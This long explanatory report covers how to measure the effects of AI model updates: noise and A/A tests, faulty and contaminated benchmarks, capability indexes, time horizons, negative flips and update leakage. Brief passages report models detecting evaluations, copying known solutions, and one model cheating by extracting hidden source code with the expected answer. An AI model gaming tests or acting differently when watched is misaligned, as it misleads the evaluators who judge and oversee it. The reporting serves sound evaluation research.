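In the example with 65 changed results, suppose an A/A test of the old version produces 30 gains and 31 losses. Most of the 65 changes after the update are then noise, and only the surplus of 15 gains over losses could be the update's effect. If the second run of the unchanged system keeps scoring higher than the first, something is probably carrying over between runs, such as the git history Anthropic found. Repeated A/A tests should give a p-value below 0.05 about one time in 20. If this happens much more often, the standard error is too small, perhaps because one server failure spoiled many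 tasks at once.

A test can pass this check and still be unable to detect a real change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore also checks its test against changes of known size. The experiment fine-tuned models on medical advice, varied the share of harmful examples from none to all, and measured the smallest share at which the test detected a shift. In a capability test, a tester could cut the token budget by known amounts and see how large a cut it takes before the score drops.

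A null result also needs a margin of error. If the old and new versions each solve 300 of 500 tasks, but their results differ on 64 tasks, the standard error of the change in success rate is 1.6 percentage points. The true change could still be a gain or loss of about 3 points, so the tester cannot conclude that the update had no effect.

### When the test itself is faulty

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

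In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated each one, and five software engineers reviewed it separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). The audit found four main types of fault.

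| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the task never mentions | Correct solutions fail |
| The task leaves out a requirement that the tests check | Reasonable solutions fail |
| The tests cover too little of the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |
| The task description points to the wrong behaviour | Solutions that follow the instructions fail |

Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find faults that the filter had missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

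A system can still pass a broken task. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score at most 73%. The 80.3% score therefore includes at least 8 to 14 points from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions. Others may come from models that reproduced the original programmer's choices, from memory or by finding the fix. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the project history.

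Impossible tasks barely distort a paired comparison, because both versions fail them. Tasks that a model can pass by remembering the solution are a bigger problem, because a newer model can score higher on them without doing any better on new bugs.

Math benchmarks can contain faulty tasks too. Epoch AI lists error rates of 43% for the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath and 40% for the fourth. When a strong model fails a task in all 100 attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first. A reference solution that passes every check shows at least that the task can be solved.

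#### Contamination from training data

A model can learn benchmark answers if its training data includes web pages, code or discussions that contain them. This contamination tends to favour the new version when an update changes the weights, because new weights are often trained on newer data, which is more likely to include the answers. If only the chips or the harness changed, any memorised answers are the same in both versions, although a new harness might lead the model to produce them more often.

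Testing the old and new models on tasks written after both models' training data ended can help show whether contamination inflated a gain. Suppose the new model gains 8 points on a public benchmark but only 2 on similar new tasks. The 6-point difference may come from contamination, though the new tasks might also differ in difficulty or leave less room to improve. Private tasks help too, but only until someone publishes them or uses them for training.

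Fresh tasks also guard against choosing a version that scored well by luck. A developer who tries 20 prompts on the same tasks and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck, even if the model has never seen those tasks. The developer therefore has to leave the fresh tasks unused until they have chosen a final version.

#### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark score can rise only slightly once a system solves almost all the solvable tasks. Suppose a system fails 20 of 500 tasks, and 12 of those are broken. A perfect new version could gain at most eight tasks, or 1.6 percentage points. McNemar's test might still detect the gain, but we could not tell from the score whether the new version was slightly better or far better.

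In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimates that most benchmarks reach this point within months. A benchmark can also miss gains because its tasks are too short. Anthropic says Qodo, a code-review company, was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests gave the model only one attempt at each answer. Qodo then built tests in which the model worked as an agent, and these captured improvements on longer tasks.

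#### Models that recognise or exploit a test

A new version can score higher because of a flaw in the test. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an apparent improvement that Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, was about to share with the company's researchers. The newer model often limited the number of rows it requested from a database, a sensible habit that happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. Much of the gain disappeared after Buleandra fixed the defect.

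Buleandra found the cause by reading the records of individual runs. More runs or a stricter p-value threshold would not have helped, because the difference between the models was real and repeatable. Anthropic also describes tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark that asked a model to reach a certain score but gave credit only for exceeding it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

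Models can often detect when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites evidence that larger models do this better, and a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model because the model appeared to detect the test. If an update changes a model's behaviour only when it detects a test, the test result will not predict what users see. Evidence on how often this matters is mixed. In one cited study, reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. Testers can compare results on obvious tests with results on realistic requests, but this cannot rule out the problem.

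### Unequal elicitation

Settings that suit one version may make the other perform worse. In a hypothetical case, a company has a harness tuned for its old model and builds another for the new one.

| | Harness tuned for the old model | Harness tuned for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 57% |
| New model | 58% | 66% |

The new model scores 2 points lower than the old one in the first harness and 9 points higher in the second. Comparing each model in its best harness gives a gain of 6 points, which is the best estimate of the change in what the models can do. The 2-point drop shows what will happen to a customer who replaces the model and changes nothing else. Running all four combinations takes more work, but it keeps a tester from confusing these two results.

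Faults in how a model is tested can change its score much more than a typical update does. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Anthropic found that the grader marked "96.12" as wrong because the answer key said "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. A later model that was no better could have appeared to gain more than 50 points if its score on the repaired test had been compared with the original 42%.

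*Why benchmarking is hard* traces similar problems to the companies that host models. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and counted technical errors as wrong answers. Some hosts cut off long responses or refused requests when they were busy. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so GPT-OSS-120B scored the same at low, medium and high effort. In such a test, an update that raised the reasoning effort would appear to have no effect.

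Hosts also made more mistakes with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with established models. A comparison on release day can therefore miss a real gain, because engineers have had months to correct the software that runs the old model. The developer's own service is a useful reference for checking other hosts' results. MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark with the company's own interface than with a common standard one.

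A tester can spot some of these problems before comparing scores. Each version should roughly reproduce its developer's published results, and both should have similar numbers of cut-off answers, failed requests and unused tokens. If one version reaches the token limit in many runs, the difference in scores partly reflects that limit.

### Trials on live requests

Even a sound benchmark contains only the tasks its makers thought to include, so companies also test updates on real requests, usually in stages with increasing exposure to users.

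In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers. This lets the company compare both versions on the same real work, count crashes and measure speed and cost before any user depends on the new system. The company still needs a way to judge the answers, because most real requests don't come with a correct one. Long conversations are also hard to test, because a user's second message responds to the old version's answer and may make no sense as a reply to the new version's. For an agent that sends emails or makes payments, the company has to block or simulate the new version's actions.

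In a staged release, the company gives the update to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a serious fault and may reveal problems that the tests missed. But a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the update raised capability, because the kinds of requests may change in the meantime. If the first users are volunteers, they may also be more skilled or more forgiving than other users.

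An A/B test avoids these problems by randomly assigning users to the old or new version during the same period. This should balance the groups' skills and requests, so a difference larger than chance would explain is probably due to the update. The company should assign each user to one version instead of assigning each request separately, especially if the system has a memory, because otherwise one version could affect the other's results.

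Each user sees only one version, so the company can't pair results from the two versions. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 63%, the company needs about 4,100 users in each group, if each user contributes one success or failure. According to Anthropic, such tests take days or weeks and reveal little about why a result changed unless someone also reads the conversations.

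A/B tests also measure the product as a whole. Users may complete more tasks because the answers are faster, shorter or more polite, even if the system can solve only the same problems as before. The metric itself can also be misleading, as kept edits were in Cursor's live test of Composer.

| Trial | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | How both versions answer the same real requests, and at what cost | How users would respond to the new answers |
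| Staged release | Serious faults in real use, with limited harm | Whether the update caused a small change in results |
| Randomised A/B test | The update's average effect on users' outcomes | Whether the effect came from greater capability or from a change in behaviour |

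## Comparing gains across many updates

A before-and-after test measures the gain from one update, but a developer may release dozens over a few years. Adding up those gains requires a scale that works for both the oldest and newest versions, and few benchmarks stay useful for that long.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A real improvement barely changes a benchmark score that is near 0% or 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off between precision and range in these tests. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is precise, but only for systems near that level. A wider spread of difficulty covers more systems but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

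Benchmark makers also revise their tests. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes one such revision, and scores from before and after it come from partly different tests. Rankings that combine several benchmarks have the same problem. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 in September and 57 in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Several tests in the November ranking are revised versions or harder subsets, which probably explains most of the difference.

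### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Overview* of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) describes a scale that combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

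| Benchmark | Slope | Score at C = 140 | Score at C = 150 | Rise in C that takes a score from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | About 35 points |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | About 13 points |

The formula also explains why scores level off near the top. Two equal rises in capability can take a score from 50% to 90% and then to only 98.8%.

Models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared on one scale if another model was tested on both. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2.

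| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | Not tested |
| Model Y | 90% | 20% |
| Model Z | Not tested | 60% |

Rearranging the formula gives

C − D = ln[score / (1 − score)] / α

Y is 11 points above X on the old benchmark, and Z is 9 points above Y on the new one, so Z is about 20 points above X. This estimate depends heavily on Y's scores: if Y had scored 95% on the old benchmark instead of 90%, the gap between X and Z would be almost 24 points.

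Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

Lee gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The 16-point rise would take a model from 50% to about 97% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, or to 78% on one with WeirdML's.

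Epoch AI's September estimate for Astra was 167. The later figure doesn't mean that the model got worse, because new results for any model or benchmark can shift the whole fit (Epoch AI, *FAQ*). Estimates that rest on the newest benchmarks are the least settled. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says the method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them yet.

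A general index can also rise while a particular skill declines. Astra scores 166 on the overall scale, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. But on Epoch AI's separate scale for software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A programmer who switched from Fable 5.1 to Astra might therefore get worse results.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a scale in more familiar units. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation times most of the tasks: it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

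p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the task's length, p(t) is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 should succeed on 70% of 3-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β) ≈ 1.2 hours

so a user who needs reliable results can trust it with much shorter tasks than the 12-hour figure suggests.

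In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warns that the horizon is not the length of time an AI system can work alone, since agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

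The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knows the code could often finish sooner. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons.

### When the measuring scale changes or runs out

METR has struggled to keep its set of tasks hard enough for new models. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others take. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. In early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a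 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

When a model solves most of the tasks, its horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) reports that its fitting procedure had unintentionally penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, although the models and their test results had not changed.

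The analysis then tried other changes on Opus 4.6's corrected result of 11 hours 59 minutes.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Replace every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success | Falls to about 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has not published | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | Falls by about 10% to 15% |

The first result is counterintuitive, since a model with fewer failures gets a shorter horizon. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve falls more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The drop on private tasks came mostly from leaving out a handful of public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

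#### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
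| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which made the estimate very uncertain. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of earlier models.

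#### How reliable is the trend?

These problems affect the measured rate of progress less than they affect any single model's horizon. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every measured horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

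Two doublings of an AI system's time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

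METR updated the measure again on November 20, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The difference between a work week and Opus 4.6's 12 hours is only a rough measure of progress, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

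### What the scales credit to the model

Neither formula has a term for the harness or the inference budget, so a better harness raises a model's C or h just as better weights would.

For the ECI, Epoch AI combines its own test results with scores from developers and independent leaderboards, and uses each model's best score on each benchmark. Newer models often have better harnesses and larger budgets, and their ECI scores include the benefit. For example, changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort. On a benchmark with the slope Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI, that difference would correspond to about 18 ECI points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and Astra. The effect on the ECI itself would be much smaller, because the index draws on dozens of benchmarks.

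METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. The harness may be a simple general-purpose one or a product such as Claude Code or Codex. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. These steps give a better estimate of what each model can do, but the trend over several years then includes progress in harnesses and larger token budgets. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget alone doubled the 80% horizon almost three times.

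A tester could separate these effects by running old models in new harnesses with larger budgets, much as Fichte and colleagues ran old solvers on a new machine. A compute-equivalent gain can also quantify the effect of a single enhancement, but calculating it requires comparing results with and without that enhancement.

The same difficulty affects claims about why progress has sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November METR report based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and ruled out faster growth in training computation. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis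 Garicano that found faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence beyond the index.

### From test scores to finished work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often coding agents completed real research tasks inside the company without human help. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates, treating the two groups of tasks as three-hour and six-hour tasks.

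| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% estimate is rough because each curve is based on only two success rates and the 80% horizon is far shorter than the tasks in the data. But Naam, whose essay sharply criticizes benchmark forecasts, reaches a similar figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI and gives 9 minutes for Google.

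Naam compares these with the 80% horizons that a model's ECI score would predict, using a rule of thumb that five ECI points equal one doubling of the horizon. The predictions were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from how human completion times are measured. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and by one estimate an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would still leave a threefold gap for OpenAI. Real tasks also tend to be less clearly defined than benchmark tasks, and success on them is harder to check.

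OpenAI's results varied by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that required code for running models. The median researcher's daily use of coding agents cost $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September, so the improvement cannot be credited to new weights alone.

More activity does not necessarily produce more finished work. He and colleagues (July 2026) found authored pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, at 2.09 times their baseline at one firm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found coding activity up by as much as 180%, but software releases up by only 30%. Delays elsewhere in the process could produce such a difference. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. If design, review and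 testing take as long as before, the time per release falls to

0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, which allows about 30% more releases. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work which agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

Tasks that require judgement show a larger gap. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. However, a single pass mark can hide progress,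 since a model could improve a great deal and still fail.

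## Finding what else an update changed

An average score can rise even when a system starts failing at tasks its users depend on. An update can also change answers unrelated to its purpose. A developer can find both problems by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing each pair of answers. Outsiders often don't know that an update has happened, so they have to compare a service's current output with its earlier output.

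### Losses behind an average gain

A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from replacing Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. On a question about the loudest animal on Earth, the old model gave the expected answer, the blue whale, and the new one answered the howler monkey.

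The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version loses:

NFR = (items right before and wrong after) / (items right before)

In the earlier example, an update raised a score from 300 to 315 tasks out of 500. The same 3-point gain can occur whether the system now fails few or many of the tasks it solved before.

| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in score | Negative flip rate |
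|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | +3 points | 3.3% |
| 40 | 25 | +3 points | 8.3% |
| 64 | 49 | +3 points | 16.3% |

If a company relies on tasks the old version could do, the new version would fail at one in thirty of them in the first case and about one in six in the last.

Published rates cover a similar range. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 nearly doubled the exact-match score but produced a regression rate of 6.7%. The rate was 22.6% for the move from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. One of the two grading prompts led to much higher rates than the other for nearly every model family.

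Some negative flips are noise. Two runs of the same typical coding agent disagree on about 112 of 500 tasks, as calculated earlier. If the agent solves 300 tasks per run and half the disagreements are losses, the unchanged agent has a negative flip rate of 56/300, or about 19%. A tester therefore needs to measure the rate in an A/A test as well as after the update. Sheng and Lu reduced the noise by having the model always choose the most likely token.

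They also tried to predict which answers an update would make wrong, so that a company could send risky requests to a person or back to the old model. On multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, the new model's confidence predicted this best. On harder mathematics and code, the difference between the two models' probabilities was more often useful. No signal worked best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

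The flips included questions that were not hard for the old model, so a company cannot find them all from the old model's confidence. Sheng and Lu tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one of the coding benchmarks had only 10 to 17 flips per update. Using the old model as a fallback also means paying to keep it running.

### Declaring what an update should change

The negative flip rate requires correct answers to compare against, which live requests rarely have. It also does not count cases where the new version replaces one wrong answer with another. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) presents a measure without these limits. Regulators already accept some changes that developers declare in advance, but this is useful only if developers can show that an update stayed within what they declared.

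Before training, the developer describes the region of inputs that the update should affect, such as medical questions. The developer also publishes a hash of the description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text later. After training, the old and new versions answer the same requests, and every changed decision outside the region counts as leakage:

leakage = (changed decisions outside the region) / (all inputs outside the region)

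Usama and Qadir used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. They treated the answer letter that a model scored highest as its decision. They updated Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. One update used 2,000 medical exam questions and another used 2,000 legal ones. A third, the policy update, trained the models to classify science and technology news as business.

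| Model | Update | Decisions changed inside the region | Decisions changed outside (leakage) | Share of all changes that fell inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen | Legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen | Policy | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama | Medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama | Legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama | Policy | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

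The last column is low partly because most questions lie outside any narrow region. In a test of 10,000 questions, 1,840 would be medical, and Qwen's medical update would change about 407 of those decisions and about 808 of the other 8,160. Across repeated training runs, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by the medical, legal and policy updates were in the declared region.

Noise explains little of this. When the researchers reran the unchanged models with the questions batched differently, 0.7% of Qwen's decisions and just under 1% of Llama's changed.

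The average score hid most of the leakage. Qwen's medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong. These figures imply that about 4.4% went from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. Another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another, which affects neither accuracy nor the negative flip rate.

Usama and Qadir found the same pattern in ten fine-tuned models that other developers had released. Between 6% and 14% of decisions differed from those of the original model, while accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points. A model adapted to Russian changed the most, with 14.1% of its decisions on English questions differing from the original's.

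#### Unintended rules

Some of the leakage occurred because a model had partly learned to prefer an option letter. In the policy update's training data, science and technology was always option D and business was always option C. More than 80% of the changed answers outside news changed to C, and none changed to D. Shuffling the options during training reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% and Llama's from 30.5% to 11.4%.

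A fourth update, which taught the models 400 false facts, had much worse side effects. The target answer was always an option that the model had previously treated as false, and Qwen learned to avoid its previous answer on every subject. It changed 98% of its decisions outside the region, and its accuracy there fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

An update's subject is a poor guide to where its side effects will appear. Neither a description of the update's purpose nor similarity to its training data predicted the changed answers much better than chance. A trial run with a quarter of the training steps predicted them well in most cases. Even so, a developer who wanted leakage below 5% would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all inputs as the update's region.

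### Keeping an update inside its region

Leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new models, which measures how far their probabilities differ. KL divergence also predicted forgetting in the retraining studies. It is written KL(old‖new) here because the old model's probabilities come first.

Let g be the old model's lead on a question, the probability of its chosen answer minus that of the runner-up. Usama and Qadir prove that the decision can change only if

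KL(old‖new) ≥ g²/2

If the old model gives A 55% and B 35%, g is 0.2 and a divergence of 0.02 could be enough to change the decision. If it gives A 95% and B 3%, g is 0.92 and the divergence has to reach about 0.42. A small shift in the probabilities can therefore change only close decisions. In the medical and legal updates, over half of outside decisions changed at near-ties, compared with less than 1% where the old model was very confident.

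The 256 trained versions came from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct editing. Across them, average KL divergence outside the region had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The average is still only a rough guide to leakage, because versions with a divergence between 0.01 and 0.03 leaked anywhere from 1.4% to 5.2%.

The usual ways to limit side effects did not solve the problem. Mixing in old examples or penalising large weight changes left leakage between 6.5% and 20.4%. Keeping only a quarter of each weight change reduced leakage to between 4.4% and 7.5%, but also reduced the policy update's intended effect from 83 points to between 36 and 45. Reinforcement learning leaked less than supervised LoRA training in all eight matched comparisons, but its leakage still ranged from 5.0% to 27.3%.

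Anchoring worked better. The developer collects ordinary requests, without correct answers, and penalises the new model for departing from the old one on them:

loss = training loss + β × average KL(old‖new) on the collected requests

The constant β sets how strongly the penalty counts. The table gives results for β = 1.

| Model | Update | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring | Intended gain (points) | Gain with anchoring (points) |
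|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen | Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen | Policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama | Medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama | Legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama | Policy | 30.5% | 2.7% | 83.1 | 83.9 |

Part of the improvement on the policy update came from removing the preference for option C. Compared with the version with shuffled options, anchoring still reduced leakage about fourfold. The table doesn't show that anchoring also reduced Qwen's gain on a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

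The collected requests need to call for answers in the same format as those the developer wants to protect. Usama and Qadir trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which changed the substance of 36.3% of its short factual answers. Anchoring on multiple-choice questions reduced this share only to 29.4%, but adding factual questions with written answers reduced it to 12.3%. How well anchoring works also depends on the model and the training settings. On a Mistral model, leakage stayed above a 5% limit in most trials.

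#### A test that needs no answer key

Leakage depends only on whether two models agree, so an operator can measure it on live requests without knowing the correct answers. Usama and Qadir also wanted a test that an operator could check after every request and stop once the evidence was strong enough.

Suppose the operator will accept leakage of up to 5% and hopes for about 1%. A simple version of the test starts with a score of 1. For each request outside the region, it multiplies the score by

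- 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, if the old and new models agree
- 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, if they disagree

The update passes when the score reaches 20. If the true leakage is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. Higher leakage pulls the average multiplier below 1. An update with no leakage passes after 73 requests, and each disagreement adds about 39 to the number of agreements it needs.

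An ordinary test becomes unreliable if someone keeps checking its result. In a simulation with a 2% limit on leakage, the researchers recalculated a standard error bound after every five requests. This test eventually passed 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the limit, when it should have passed no more than 5%. The sequential test passed 3.3% of them.

None of the ordinary medical, legal or policy updates met a 5% limit. With anchoring, all six met it after 200 to 1,750 requests, using a more cautious version of the test above and, in some cases, a larger β. They passed again when the researchers retrained them and tested them on questions held back until the end.

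Small changes can also build up over a series of updates. After four ordinary updates, Qwen's decisions differed from the original model's on 19.0% of the inputs outside all the declared regions, compared with 4.3% after four anchored updates.

An update can pass the test without being safe or useful. The test counts helpful changes outside the region as leakage and does not assess the changes inside it. An average can also hide heavy damage to a small subject. One anchored version of the false-facts update changed only 5.3% of Qwen's decisions outside the region but about 90% of its answers on closely related facts. A developer who cares about such a subject has to test it separately.

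#### Why open-ended chat failed the test

For conversations, Usama and Qadir used 2,000 opening messages from real users, with responses of up to 256 tokens. Another model judged whether each new response had the same substance as the old one. Changing only the batch size altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's. The rounding differences described earlier have larger effects in long responses.

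An update cannot meet a limit of 5% or 10% when the noise alone exceeds it. Ordinary updates changed 40% to 51% of the responses. Anchored updates changed 23% to 25% on Qwen, about the same as adding tiny random weights did, and 28% to 36% on Llama. Anchoring therefore seems to help in chat too, but nobody can yet certify it this way. The researchers did not check the judging model against human judgments, so some counted changes may be mistakes.

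Software that gives the same result for every batch size would remove much of this noise. Another option is to certify only changes that exceed those a tiny random disturbance would cause.

### Updates that nobody explained

Declared regions work only if the developer wants to show what an update did. Users of commercial systems have often had to infer what changed from the output.

In 2023 many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and OpenAI denied degrading it. Chen and colleagues' comparison of the March and June versions seemed to prove the users right. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the most striking figure from the first version of the paper, a fall in accuracy on 500 prime numbers from 97.6% to 2.4%. In the revised test, described earlier, accuracy fell less, from 84.0% to 51.1%.

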